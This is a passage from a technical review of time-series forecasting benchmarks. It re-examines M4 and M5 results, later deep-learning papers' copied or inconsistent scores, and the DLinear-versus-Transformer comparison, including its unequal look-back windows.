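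### The share of M5 teams that beat exponential smoothing

M5, held in 2020, suited machine learning better than M4 did. Entrants forecast Walmart's daily unit sales from related series and could also use prices and calendar events. The strongest benchmark was exponential smoothing, applied to each product in each store, with the forecasts added up to get the totals. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5%, beat this benchmark.

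The share is low partly because an open contest with thousands of teams attracts many beginners. The best teams beat the benchmark by a wide margin, but most of them relied on gradient-boosted trees, so M5 is stronger evidence for machine learning in general than for deep networks.

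## M4 scores in later deep learning papers

Since 2022, many papers on new forecasting networks have reported M4 results alongside their long-horizon results. *TimesNet* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared sixteen networks on all 100,000 series, and later papers have copied many of its scores.

Their own model, TimesNet, is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over its input. It finds the strongest repeating waves in the look-back window and, for each one, folds the window into a table. For example, a wave that repeats every 12 months turns a window of 36 monthly values into a table with 12 rows and 3 columns. Each column holds one year, and each row holds the same calendar month from each year. Filters taken from image recognition then pick up patterns across neighbouring months and years together. TimesNet does this for five waves and averages the results, giving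 stronger waves more weight.

### The 2018 methods put back into the table

Wu and colleagues describe TimesNet as state of the art in short-term forecasting. Their M4 table contains no statistical method and none of the 2018 entries. M4's test values are fixed, so the official scores are directly comparable with theirs. The table below combines both sets of scores.

| Method | Origin of the score | sMAPE | OWA |
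|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS, full ensemble | Oreshkin and colleagues | 11.135 | 0.795 |
| ES-RNN (1st in 2018) | M4 | 11.374 | 0.821 |
| FFORMA (2nd) | M4 | 11.720 | 0.838 |
| ProLogistica Soft (3rd) | M4 | 11.845 | 0.841 |
| TimesNet | Wu and colleagues | 11.829 | 0.851 |
| N-BEATS, no ensemble | Wu and colleagues | 11.851 | 0.855 |
| Legaki and Koutsouri (8th) | M4 | 11.986 | 0.861 |
| N-HiTS | Wu and colleagues | 11.927 | 0.861 |
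| Theta | M4 | 12.309 | 0.897 |
| Comb | M4 | 12.555 | 0.898 |
| Best pure machine learning entry (23rd) | M4 | 12.894 | 0.915 |
| FEDformer | Wu and colleagues | 12.840 | 0.918 |
| Non-stationary Transformer | Wu and colleagues | 12.780 | 0.930 |
| Autoformer | Wu and colleagues | 12.909 | 0.939 |
| Naive2 | M4 | 13.564 | 1.000 |
| TCN | Wu and colleagues | 13.961 | 1.023 |
| LightTS | Wu and colleagues | 13.525 | 1.051 |
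| DLinear | Wu and colleagues | 13.639 | 1.051 |
| ETSformer | Wu and colleagues | 14.718 | 1.172 |
| Informer | Wu and colleagues | 14.086 | 1.230 |
| LogTrans | Wu and colleagues | 16.018 | 1.378 |
| Pyraformer | Wu and colleagues | 16.987 | 1.480 |
| Reformer | Wu and colleagues | 18.200 | 1.775 |
| LSSL | Wu and colleagues | 67.156 | 8.021 |
| LSTM | Wu and colleagues | 160.031 | 12.642 |

TimesNet and N-BEATS without its ensemble would both have finished between third and eighth place in 2018. N-HiTS, a successor to N-BEATS, ties with the eighth-placed entry, which was Theta on transformed data. Only these three of the sixteen networks beat Theta or Comb. FEDformer, the best of the Transformers, would have finished in about 24th place, just behind the best pure machine learning entry. Ten of the sixteen are less accurate than Naive2.

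The ranking also hides the networks' poor results on the less common frequencies. TimesNet does well on yearly series, with an OWA of 0.786, compared with 0.778 for ES-RNN and 0.867 for Comb. On monthly series it scores 0.878, compared with 0.836 for ES-RNN and 0.920 for Comb. But on the 5,000 weekly, daily and hourly series its OWA is 1.035, and all sixteen networks are worse than Naive2. ES-RNN scored 0.920 on the same series, even though Smyl had largely neglected them.

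Some of the scores at the bottom of the table are weak evidence about the type of network. The LSTM has an sMAPE of about 160, out of a maximum of 200, which is what a forecast would score if it were always one ninth of the true value. ES-RNN, whose network also consists of LSTMs, won the competition, so a score this bad suggests a fault in the scaling or training of that run.

### Why DLinear loses to Naive2

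DLinear is the linear baseline that most later papers include. It splits the look-back window into a moving average and a remainder, applies a linear map to each, and adds the two forecasts. Its OWA follows from its own scores and those of Naive2, which had an sMAPE of 13.564 and a MASE of 1.912 in M4:

$$\text{OWA}_{\text{DLinear}} = \frac12\left[\frac{13.639}{13.564}+\frac{2.095}{1.912}\right] = \frac12\,(1.006+1.096) = 1.051$$

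The same two divisors also reproduce the OWA printed for TimesNet, N-BEATS, FEDformer and Informer to three decimals, so Wu and colleagues evidently used M4's official reference scores. Their printed formula for MASE takes its denominator from the test period. Dividing a MASE calculated that way by M4's reference MASE of 1.912 would be meaningless, so their code probably follows M4's definition.

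DLinear is thus 5% worse than Naive2, so a network can beat DLinear on M4 and still lose to Naive2. Most of the gap comes from MASE, since DLinear's sMAPE is only 0.6% higher than Naive2's.

DLinear's results also vary by frequency. On monthly series, which make up almost half of M4, it has an OWA of 0.956 and beats FEDformer (1.012), Autoformer (1.002) and the Non-stationary Transformer (0.998), all of which rank above it overall. It does worse than Naive2 on yearly series (1.058), quarterly series (1.106) and the weekly, daily and hourly group (1.487).

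The yearly result is the most puzzling because DLinear could have matched Naive2 but learned worse weights. On yearly data, Naive2 repeats the last value. A linear map can do the same by giving the last value a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. DLinear can too, because it becomes an ordinary linear map when it uses the same map for the moving average and the remainder.

One possible cause is the short look-back window. *ModernTCN* (Luo and Wang, 2024) follows the protocol of Wu and colleagues and describes the window as twice the horizon. That gives DLinear 12 values on yearly series, 16 on quarterly and 36 on monthly, whereas linear baselines on the long-horizon benchmark often receive several hundred. Wu and colleagues took the baselines' settings from the original papers or official code, and DLinear's designers had chosen its settings for long recordings. A short window probably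 reduces accuracy somewhat, but it can't explain why DLinear does worse than a rule that uses only one value.

Lack of data is not a convincing explanation either. A yearly training example needs 18 values, 12 for the window and 6 for the horizon, so the shortest series, with 13 values, can't supply a complete one. But the average yearly history has 31 values, enough for 14 overlapping examples. The 23,000 series together provide more than 300,000 examples, while each of DLinear's two maps has only 72 weights, apart from any constant terms. Sharing weights across series doesn't necessarily make forecasts poor, since a linear regression with shared weights beat both ARIMA and ETS on yearly data in the M3 re-test by Makridakis and colleagues.

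The most plausible cause is that M4 series differ enormously in level and DLinear does not put them on a common scale. RLinear, another linear baseline, subtracts each window's mean, divides by the window's standard deviation, applies one linear map, and then reverses the scaling. Luo and Wang report an sMAPE of 12.473 and an OWA of 0.898 for RLinear, the same OWA as Comb's. TimesNet also includes this kind of normalisation.

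This comparison does not isolate the effect of normalisation. Luo and Wang report the same DLinear score as the TimesNet paper, which does not include RLinear, so the two linear models' scores probably come from different runs. DLinear also uses a moving average, which RLinear does not. Training otherwise identical DLinear models with and without normalisation would show how much of the gap is due to normalisation. Depending on the model chosen, "the linear baseline" on M4 can be 5% worse than Naive2 or as good as Comb.

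### Why N-BEATS scores worse than in its own paper

The TimesNet paper gives N-BEATS an OWA of 0.855, compared with 0.795 in the N-BEATS paper. Wu and colleagues removed the ensemble "for fair comparisons", according to a footnote.

| Series | Full ensemble, original paper | No ensemble, TimesNet paper | Increase in OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.758 | 0.794 | 5% |
| Quarterly | 0.800 | 0.886 | 11% |
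| Monthly | 0.819 | 0.880 | 7% |
| Weekly, daily, hourly | 0.840 | 1.053 | 25% |
| All | 0.795 | 0.855 | 8% |

Error should rise somewhat without the averaging, but the ensemble also combined models with look-back windows of two to seven times the horizon. If Wu and colleagues used their usual window for N-BEATS too, they removed all the longer windows.

This could matter a lot for hourly series, which Castle and colleagues treat as having both a daily cycle and a weekly cycle of 168 hours. A window of twice the horizon covers 96 hours, so it does not include the same hour one week earlier. The longest window in the original ensemble covers 336 hours, or two weeks. The shorter window may help explain why the loss is so large in the last group, although only 414 of its 5,000 series are hourly. No published comparison separates the effect of the windows from that of averaging many networks.

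There is a case for removing the ensemble, because averaging improves almost any network and comparing one TimesNet with 180 N-BEATS networks would not show which design is better. Without ensembles, though, the two models score almost the same. TimesNet's OWA is 0.5% lower overall, and N-BEATS is slightly ahead on quarterly series (0.886 against 0.890). The comparison also can't support a claim about the best accuracy achieved on M4, because the full N-BEATS ensemble, from three years earlier, was 7% better than TimesNet.

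The small margin could also reflect choices made on the test data. Wu and colleagues list no validation examples for any M4 frequency. For yearly data, they list 23,000 training and 23,000 test examples. They chose five waves for TimesNet after comparing its average M4 score for different numbers of waves. Without validation data, they presumably made that comparison on the test period. Oreshkin and colleagues, by contrast, had set aside the end of each series' history for such choices.

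### How later papers reuse the scores

Copying an M4 score from an earlier paper is legitimate in principle, because the test series and error measures are fixed and a correct score from 2018 or 2022 remains valid. But copying also repeats typing errors and scores from weak runs.

*TimeMixer* (2024) introduces a network that represents a series at several time scales and adds up the forecasts from each. Its M4 table repeats the scores of TimesNet, DLinear, FEDformer and most of the other networks from the earlier table, but it gives N-BEATS a MASE of 1.559, where Wu and colleagues have 1.599. The OWA printed for N-BEATS is still 0.855, which matches a MASE of 1.599, whereas 1.559 would give 0.845. The public leaderboard Codesota also lists the N-BEATS MASE as 1.56. It labels M4 errors "Higher is better", so in October 2026 it ranked the model with the largest sMAPE first and the 2018 winner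 last.

Other errors are easy to spot by comparing columns. TimeMixer's own quarterly OWA is printed as 0.825, 7% lower than TimesNet's, although its sMAPE and MASE are only about 1% lower. The correct value is probably close to 0.88. *TVNet* (Li, Li and Diao, 2025) repeats the scores from the ModernTCN paper but prints ModernTCN's MASE as 11.556 instead of 1.556, which puts it last of the twelve networks on MASE instead of second.

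The best score in each new paper has improved slowly:

| Network | Year | sMAPE | OWA | Position among the 2018 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 2022 | 11.829 | 0.851 | Between third and eighth |
| TimeMixer | 2024 | 11.723 | 0.840 | Between second and third |
| ModernTCN | 2024 | 11.698 | 0.838 | Level with second |
| TVNet | 2025 | 11.671 | 0.832 | Between first and second |

ModernTCN and TVNet are both convolutional networks. ModernTCN uses unusually long filters, and TVNet adjusts its filters to each segment of the series. OWA fell by 2% from TimesNet to TVNet. Codesota also lists TimeMixer++, a later version of TimeMixer, with an OWA of 0.821, the same as ES-RNN's. But its listed sMAPE of 11.448 and MASE of 1.49 would give an OWA of about 0.81, so at least one of the three figures is wrong. The 2019 N-BEATS ensemble still has a better OWA than either 0.821 or 0.81.

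These scores are better than they may look beside the 2018 leaders, which all combined several models or forecasts. The tables don't show how an ensemble of TVNets would compare with N-BEATS. Such small differences between networks are also hard to interpret, because M4 scores can depend heavily on design details. When TimeMixer was run without the part that mixes seasonal patterns across time scales, its sMAPE rose from 11.723 to 13.051, worse than Comb's 12.555. Removing the whole block that contains this part raised it only to 12.468. The OWA values in this comparison are also unreliable. The variant without seasonal mixing has a printed OWA of 0.962, but its sMAPE and MASE imply 0.919.

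### Conflicting scores for the same network

PatchTST, a Transformer that uses patches as tokens, has at least three different scores on M4. *TimeMixer* reports an sMAPE of 13.152, and Luo and Wang report 11.807. They also report different scores for the convolutional networks MICN and SCINet.

| Network | sMAPE, *TimeMixer* | sMAPE, Luo and Wang | OWA, *TimeMixer* | OWA, Luo and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
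| PatchTST | 13.152 | 11.807 | 0.998 | 0.851 |
| SCINet | 15.542 | 12.369 | 1.309 | 0.894 |
| MICN | 19.638 | 13.130 | 2.279 | 0.980 |

The papers that introduced TimeMixer and ModernTCN report very different M4 scores for some of the same networks. PatchTST is no better than Naive2 in one paper and as good as TimesNet in the other. SCINet is far worse than Naive2 in one and slightly better than Comb in the other. These differences are many times larger than the 0.002 that separates TimeMixer from ModernTCN.

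*Times2D* (Nematirad, Pahwa and Natarajan, 2025) gives the third version of PatchTST's score, with an sMAPE of 13.477 on yearly series, 10.380 on quarterly and 12.959 on monthly. It omits the weekly, daily and hourly series. If PatchTST's error on those was about 5%, close to TimesNet's, its overall sMAPE would be about 12.06.

More than half of the difference between this figure and the 13.152 in *TimeMixer* comes from yearly series, where *TimeMixer* reports 16.463. A yearly window has only 12 values to divide into patches, so the result may depend heavily on the patch length and on how the code pads short windows. This explanation is a guess, but the pattern suggests that the two runs handled short series differently.

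Times2D itself folds the window into tables much as TimesNet does and adds information about how fast the series is changing. Nematirad and colleagues present it as state of the art in short-term forecasting, but the result depends on which TimesNet scores they use:

| Series | Times2D | TimesNet, according to Nematirad and colleagues | TimesNet, according to Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
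| Yearly | 0.787 | 0.918 | 0.786 |
| Quarterly | 0.915 | 0.923 | 0.890 |
| Monthly | 0.898 | 0.957 | 0.878 |

On yearly series, Times2D matches the score that Wu and colleagues reported for their own model, but it is 2% to 3% worse on the other two. In the newer table, N-HiTS does better than Times2D on quarterly series, with an OWA of 0.893.

The same paper gives DLinear a yearly sMAPE of 15.11, compared with 16.965 in the TimesNet paper. All nine of its DLinear figures are identical to scores published earlier for GPT4TS, a forecaster built on a fine-tuned language model. The column is therefore probably mislabelled, which makes it unreliable evidence about linear baselines on M4.

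### What the missing statistical methods would add

The M4 tables in these five papers, published between 2022 and 2025, all omit Comb, Theta, ARIMA and Naive2. Each table reports OWA, so readers who remember that Naive2 scores 1 can see that DLinear and Informer do worse than Naive2. However, they would have to look elsewhere to find that Comb scores 0.898.

All five papers claim that a network is state of the art at forecasting, which makes leaving out statistical methods harder to justify than if they claimed only that one network is better than another. The usual defence would be that the papers compare network designs, and that statistical methods don't belong in that comparison because they are fitted to each series separately. But the papers could have included these methods without running them, because the organisers had already published their scores on the same test series.

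Their absence affects the older networks most. In the TimesNet table, FEDformer ranks above twelve other networks and Autoformer above ten, yet both score worse than Comb. The strongest recent networks, TimeMixer, ModernTCN and TVNet, beat Comb by 6% to 7%. Their lead over the best statistical methods of 2018 is much smaller. Legaki and Koutsouri's version of Theta scored 0.861, 2% to 3% worse than these three networks, and ProLogistica Soft's weighted average of statistical forecasts scored 0.841, within about 1% of all three.

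## The 2022 test of one-layer linear models against Transformers

DLinear does worse than Naive2 on M4, but its designers built it for the long-horizon benchmark. Zeng and colleagues compared DLinear and two other linear models with five Transformers on all nine datasets in that benchmark. They reported that the linear models were more accurate in every case, often by 20% to 50%. The only other simple baseline in the comparison was a naive rule called Repeat, which repeats the last value.

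### Why earlier comparisons favored Transformers

The original Transformer produces its output one piece at a time. Informer, published in 2021, forecasts the whole horizon at once, which is called direct forecasting, and the forecasting Transformers that followed did the same. The non-Transformer baselines, such as ARIMA and DeepAR, all used iterated forecasts, which predict one step at a time and use each prediction to make the next. Informer therefore differed from them in two ways, attention and direct forecasting, and a lower error could have come from either.

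Zeng and colleagues tested their hypothesis about direct forecasting with the simplest direct forecaster they could think of, a single linear layer without attention. If it matched the Transformers, attention would not be needed to explain the Transformers' lead over older methods.

This design can show that attention is unnecessary for a given score, but it can't measure how much direct forecasting contributes. That would require running the same linear model both directly and step by step. *Effectively Modeling Time Series with Simple Discrete State Spaces* (2023) rightly concludes only that the Transformers' success may come from learning to forecast the entire horizon. The poor result of the iterated linear regression in the M3 re-test is consistent with this, although its look-back window was also much shorter.

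### Linear, DLinear and NLinear

The basic model, Linear, is the map **ŷ** = *W***x** from the look-back window to the horizon. In DLinear, the moving average of the window, **t** = *A***x**, serves as an estimate of the trend, and the trend and the remainder each have their own map:

$$\hat{\mathbf y} = W_t\,\mathbf t + W_s\,(\mathbf x - \mathbf t)$$

Autoformer and FEDformer, two of the Transformers in the comparison, split a series into trend and remainder in the same way.

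NLinear subtracts the last value of the window, *x<sub>L</sub>*, from every value, applies a linear map, and adds the last value back:

$$\hat{\mathbf y} = W(\mathbf x - x_L\mathbf 1) + x_L\mathbf 1$$

Here **1** is a list of ones of the appropriate length. Suppose the window is 100, 104, 110. NLinear subtracts the last value, which gives −10, −6, 0. If the map gives the middle value a weight of −0.5 and the others a weight of 0, the result is 3, and adding back 110 gives a forecast of 113. If the whole series later moves up by 50, the window becomes 150, 154, 160 and the forecast also rises by 50, to 163. Linear's forecast may rise by a different amount, such as 45 if its weights add up to 0.9. NLinear is therefore useful when the level of a series in the test period differs from its level in training.

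All three models are linear in the window. Substituting *A***x** for **t** in the DLinear formula gives

$$\hat{\mathbf y} = \left[W_s + (W_t - W_s)A\right]\mathbf x,$$

so Linear could produce any forecast that DLinear can. NLinear is a Linear model in which the weights for each future step must add up to 1. The three differ in which weights training is likely to find, and this can affect accuracy a lot.

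The linear models don't use the covariates that the Transformers receive, and some Transformers are less accurate without them. When Zeng and colleagues removed the covariates from Autoformer on the Traffic dataset, its MSE at horizon 336 rose from 0.676 to 0.908.

### Results on the nine datasets

FEDformer, which applies attention to the frequencies in a series instead of individual time steps, was the strongest of the five Transformers. The table gives the MSE at the shortest horizon, 24 steps for ILI and 96 for the other datasets.

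| Dataset | Linear | DLinear | NLinear | FEDformer | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.182 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| Exchange | 0.082 | 0.081 | 0.089 | 0.148 | 0.081 |
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.374 | 0.376 | 1.295 |
| ETTh2 | 0.288 | 0.289 | 0.277 | 0.346 | 0.432 |
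| ETTm1 | 0.308 | 0.299 | 0.306 | 0.379 | 1.214 |
| ETTm2 | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.203 | 0.266 |
| ILI | 1.947 | 2.215 | 1.683 | 3.228 | 6.587 |

The advantage varies widely by dataset. The best linear model's MSE is 27% lower than FEDformer's on Electricity and 48% lower on ILI, but on ETTh1 the difference is about half a percent.

On Exchange, Repeat beat every Transformer at all four horizons:

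| Horizon | Repeat | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.148 |
| 192 | 0.167 | 0.157 | 0.271 |
| 336 | 0.305 | 0.305 | 0.460 |
| 720 | 0.823 | 0.643 | 1.195 |

Zeng and colleagues put Repeat's advantage over the Transformers on Exchange at around 45%, which is right for horizon 96, but it shrinks to 31% at horizon 720. They think the Transformers overfit to sudden changes in the training data and then predict trends that do not occur. DLinear only ties with Repeat at two of the four horizons, so Exchange is weak evidence for linear models. It mainly shows that the Transformers added error to a series whose last value is already a good forecast.

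Wu and colleagues later listed results for thirteen models on Exchange in the TimesNet paper, including TimesNet and DLinear, but no naive rule. Repeat also has lower errors than all thirteen at every horizon, although its lead over the best of them is only 1% at horizon 720.

### Longer look-back windows

A forecaster that uses past data well should become more accurate when given more of it. Zeng and colleagues varied the input window from 24 to 720 steps while forecasting the next 720 steps of the Electricity dataset. The linear models became much more accurate as the window grew, while the Transformers stayed about the same or got worse. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the Transformers overfit to noise in long windows.

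In a related test, Zeng and colleagues forecast the same 720 steps from an input window that ended 96 steps earlier. FEDformer's MSE rose from 0.251 to 0.265 on Electricity and from 0.631 to 0.645 on Traffic. Autoformer's rose from 0.255 to 0.287 on Electricity and hardly changed on Traffic. They take this as a sign that long-horizon forecasts depend mainly on stable trends and cycles. That is plausible, but the test provides little evidence about Transformers in particular. With hourly data, the gap is four days in a forecast that covers thirty, so any method that relies on daily cycles would lose little accuracy.

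### Shuffled inputs

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the order of the inputs affected the Transformers' accuracy. They either shuffled the values in the input window at random or swapped its two halves. The table shows the average change in MSE over four horizons.

| Dataset and change | Linear | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, shuffled | +27.3% | −0.1% | +0.1% | +2.0% |
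| Exchange, halves swapped | +46.8% | +0.2% | +1.1% | +0.2% |
| ETTh1, shuffled | +81.1% | +73.3% | +56.9% | −0.1% |
| ETTh1, halves swapped | +4.8% | +3.4% | +0.5% | −0.2% |

(The published averages for Informer are in the wrong rows, and the table above follows the individual scores.)

The Exchange result helps explain why Repeat won there. The most recent exchange rate is by far the most useful value in the window, and a model whose error stays the same after shuffling cannot be giving it any special weight. Even with shuffled inputs, Linear had an MSE of 0.133 at horizon 96, lower than FEDformer's 0.161 with inputs in the correct order.

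On ETTh1, however, FEDformer lost almost as much accuracy from shuffling as Linear did. The claim that Transformers ignore order holds for Informer on both datasets, but for FEDformer and Autoformer only on Exchange. FEDformer and Autoformer have built-in components for finding cycles, and ETTh1 has clearer cycles than exchange rates do.

Swapping the halves of the window probably did little harm on ETTh1 because of the window's length. If the window was 96 hours long, the swap moved every value by exactly two days, so each reading kept its time of day.

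### Informer reduced to a linear layer

Zeng and colleagues also simplified Informer in three stages. They first replaced each attention layer with a linear layer, then removed all other components except the embedding (the layer that turns each time step into a token), and finally kept only one linear layer.

| Dataset, horizon | Informer | Attention replaced | Embedding and linear layers | One linear layer |
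|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, 96 | 0.865 | 0.613 | 0.454 | 0.400 |
| ETTh1, 720 | 1.181 | 0.902 | 1.051 | 0.515 |
| Exchange, 96 | 0.847 | 1.003 | 0.173 | 0.084 |
| Exchange, 720 | 2.478 | 2.102 | 2.026 | 0.763 |

Over two datasets and four horizons, the error fell in 22 of the 24 steps that replaced or removed a component. In one exception, on Exchange at horizon 96, replacing attention made the forecasts worse, and nearly all of the improvement came from removing the other components. Attention was therefore not always the cause of the higher error.

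The experiment also covers only Informer, which was already far behind FEDformer. It shows that most of Informer's components made its forecasts worse on these two datasets, but it doesn't show the same for FEDformer, whose MSE of 0.376 on ETTh1 at horizon 96 is lower than the single linear layer's 0.400.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the Transformers did poorly because they had too little training data. They trained FEDformer and Autoformer on one year of Traffic, about 70% of the full training period, and the error was usually slightly lower than with the full period. For FEDformer at horizon 96, it fell from 0.587 to 0.568. This makes it less likely that a little more data would have helped, but we can't infer from it what ten or a hundred times as much would do.

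### The best of three variants, and copied scores

For each dataset and horizon, the improvement column in Zeng and colleagues' main table compares the best Transformer with whichever of the three linear models had the lowest test error. A forecaster would have to choose a linear model before seeing the test data. On ETTh2 at horizon 720, DLinear's MSE of 0.605 was worse than FEDformer's 0.463, but the column shows an improvement because NLinear's MSE was 0.394.

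This choice inflates the margins more than it changes which model wins. NLinear alone had a lower MSE than FEDformer in all 36 dataset-horizon combinations. But on Exchange at horizon 720, the reported 46% improvement comes from DLinear, and NLinear would have given only 14%.

Zeng and colleagues ran the linear models, Repeat and Pyraformer themselves, but copied the scores of FEDformer, Autoformer, Informer and LogTrans from the paper that introduced FEDformer. For their shuffling experiment, they ran three of these four models themselves, and the new scores on unshuffled inputs sometimes differ a lot from the copied ones. On ETTh1 at horizon 720, Informer's copied MSE is 1.181 and its new one is 2.720. FEDformer's MSE fell from 0.506 to 0.468 in the new run, which would reduce NLinear's advantage over it from 13% to 6%.

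The same new runs contain a result that goes against the headline. With intact inputs on ETTh1, FEDformer beat Linear at every horizon:

| Horizon | Linear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.395 | 0.376 |
| 192 | 0.447 | 0.419 |
| 336 | 0.490 | 0.447 |
| 720 | 0.520 | 0.468 |

Linear's scores here are close to DLinear's scores elsewhere with a 96-step window. The shuffling experiment therefore probably used this shorter window for both models, unlike the main comparison.

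### 336 past steps against 96

The most serious objection to the comparison is that, in the main table, the linear models received 336 past time steps as input and the Transformers 96. The text of the 2023 conference version doesn't mention this difference, but the longer version explains it in an appendix. Zeng and colleagues justify it on the grounds that longer windows helped the linear models on most datasets, while most Transformers' results fluctuated or got worse, so each kind of model received a window that suited it.

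The defence of giving the linear models 336 input steps and the Transformers 96 is reasonable. A practitioner wants to know which model forecasts best and has no reason to withhold data from a model that can use it. If a Transformer forecasts best with 96 steps, giving it 336 would only make the comparison easier for the linear models.

But the defence depends on how well the Transformers were set up for longer windows. A network that overfits with 336 steps may need fewer layers, a lower learning rate or more regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting). Abdelmalak and colleagues later ran a larger study of look-back windows and point out that, unlike earlier window tests, it retuned all other settings for each length. PatchTST, a Transformer published soon after DLinear, uses windows of 336 or 512 steps, so attention itself does not prevent a model from benefiting from long windows.

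The unequal windows also make the result harder to explain. On Traffic, as on M4's hourly series, 336 steps cover a full week but 96 do not. DLinear may therefore beat FEDformer on Traffic because its longer window includes the same day of the previous week, rather than because it lacks attention. The Transformers receive the day of the week as a covariate, but this indicates only what is typical for that day, not what happened a week earlier.

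Hugging Face disputes the headline claim more directly in *Transformer 模型能够有效地进行时间序列预测 (使用 Autoformer)*, the Chinese edition of a blog post. It reports that Transformers did better than DLinear on the measures it chose when the models had the same settings and similar sizes.

### The same comparison with 96 steps for every model

The long-horizon results in the TimesNet paper offer a check, because Wu and colleagues gave every model 96 past steps, or 36 on ILI. They ran DLinear's official code and changed only the input and output lengths. The table below gives the MSE averaged over four horizons. It also includes DLinear's average from the original comparison, except for ILI, which is too short for the usual windows.

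| Dataset | DLinear, 336 steps | DLinear, 96 steps | FEDformer, 96 steps | TimesNet, 96 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.166 | 0.212 | 0.214 | 0.192 |
| Traffic | 0.434 | 0.625 | 0.610 | 0.620 |
| Weather | 0.246 | 0.265 | 0.309 | 0.259 |
| Exchange | 0.297 | 0.354 | 0.519 | 0.416 |
| ETTh1 | 0.423 | 0.456 | 0.440 | 0.458 |
| ETTh2 | 0.431 | 0.559 | 0.437 | 0.414 |
| ETTm1 | 0.357 | 0.403 | 0.448 | 0.400 |
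| ETTm2 | 0.267 | 0.350 | 0.305 | 0.291 |
| ILI | – | 2.616 | 2.847 | 2.139 |

With input windows of equal length, DLinear beats FEDformer on five datasets and loses on four. One of the five wins, on Electricity, is by only 1%. DLinear loses on that dataset at horizon 96, which is usually the first example given in this comparison. Its MSE there rises from 0.140 with the longer window to 0.197 with the equal one, just above FEDformer's 0.193, so its entire 27% advantage depended on the longer window.

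DLinear does better when each horizon is counted separately, winning 23 of the 36 comparisons. It also wins on six of the nine datasets by mean absolute error. But it sometimes loses by a wide margin. On ETTh2 at horizon 720, its MSE is 0.831, compared with 0.463 for FEDformer. DLinear is the only linear baseline in Wu and colleagues' table, and it is not always the best one. The table omits NLinear, which did well on ETTh2 at that horizon in the original comparison.

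The original conclusion still holds for the older Transformers. DLinear beats Informer, Pyraformer and LogTrans on all nine datasets with equal windows, mostly by a wide margin, and it beats Autoformer on seven. Two newer Transformers in the table each beat DLinear on five datasets. These are ETSformer, which builds exponential smoothing into a Transformer, and the Non-stationary Transformer, which normalises each window.

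TimesNet's reported advantage over DLinear also depends on the look-back window. With 96 steps each, TimesNet beats DLinear on seven of nine datasets. But DLinear with 336 steps beats TimesNet with 96 on seven of the eight datasets with both scores available, and on Traffic its MSE is 30% lower. TimesNet might also improve with more input, but Wu and colleagues' table has no results for this. Fixing the window at 96 is therefore no more neutral than the original arrangement, because it limits the models that can use a longer history. DLinear was also somewhat disadvantaged because its other settings, such as the learning rate, had not been chosen for the short window.

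### Tuning the window for each task

A fairer approach is to let each model choose its own window on validation data. Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* for six architectures on seven of the standard datasets, leaving out Exchange and ILI. They let each model use 96, 192, 336, 512 or 720 past steps. For every combination of model, dataset and horizon, they ran an automatic search over 20 configurations of the window and other settings, kept the one with the lowest validation error, and averaged its test error over five random starting points.

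Abdelmalak and colleagues tested four of the architectures in two versions, which made ten models in all. A channel-independent model, such as DLinear, forecasts each channel from its own past only, while a channel-dependent model also uses the other channels. The best window was 96 steps in only 11% of cases for channel-independent models, but 96 or 192 steps in 55% of cases for channel-dependent ones. In an earlier version of the study, they note that windows of 336 or 720 steps were consistently best for DLinear. The common practice of giving every model 96 steps therefore puts models like DLinear at the greatest disadvantage.

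The average ranks over the seven datasets, with 1 as the best possible, were as follows:

| Model | Channel-independent | Channel-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST (Transformer) | 2.14 | 5.43 |
| TSMixer (no attention) | 2.71 | 5.00 |
| TimeMixer (no attention) | 5.29 | 6.57 |
| DLinear (linear) | 5.43 | – |
| iTransformer (Transformer) | – | 5.86 |
| Crossformer (Transformer) | 7.29 | 8.14 |

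DLinear ranks in the middle, ahead of iTransformer and both versions of Crossformer, all later Transformers, but clearly behind the channel-independent PatchTST. On some datasets it nearly matches the best model. Its average MSE on ETTh1 is 0.423, compared with 0.422 for PatchTST, and on Electricity it is 0.162 against 0.159. The gap is much larger on ETTh2, where DLinear's average MSE is 0.507, compared with 0.363 for the best model, iTransformer, and DLinear's scores vary widely between random starting points. The comparison again omits NLinear.

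DLinear's rank may also be too low because of one odd result. Abdelmalak and colleagues report an MSE of 0.374 for it on Weather at horizon 96, which is higher than its error at horizon 720 (0.316) and more than twice the 0.176 that Zeng and colleagues found. With that earlier score, DLinear would come fourth on Weather instead of ninth. Some Traffic scores are also doubtful. Abdelmalak and colleagues copied them from another paper after running out of memory, and the figures for PatchTST and TimeMixer are identical at all four horizons. FEDformer, the main Transformer compared with DLinear in 2022, is not among the six architectures, so the study doesn't show how it would have done with a tuned window.

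Abdelmalak and colleagues then repeated the test on six simulated datasets from chaotic systems, such as a double pendulum, in which the channels affect each other. DLinear came last on five of the six. At horizon 96 on a simulated cell cycle, its MSE was 0.866, compared with 0.035 for the channel-dependent Crossformer.

They attribute such results to the links between channels and argue that models must account for these links explicitly. Their own results are at least as much evidence that DLinear's linearity is the cause. The channel-independent Crossformer, which like DLinear cannot use the other channels, had an MSE of 0.036 on the same data, so nearly all of the gap remains.

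Zeng and colleagues had named chaotic systems as an example of series nobody can forecast far ahead. The simulations mostly support this at long horizons. On the Lorenz system, a classic example of chaos, Crossformer's MSE rises from 0.266 at horizon 96 to 0.914 at horizon 720, close to DLinear's 0.978 and to the score of about 1 that a constant forecast would get. At horizon 96, however, the series had a learnable pattern that a linear model could not represent.

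## PatchTST against linear models under equal conditions

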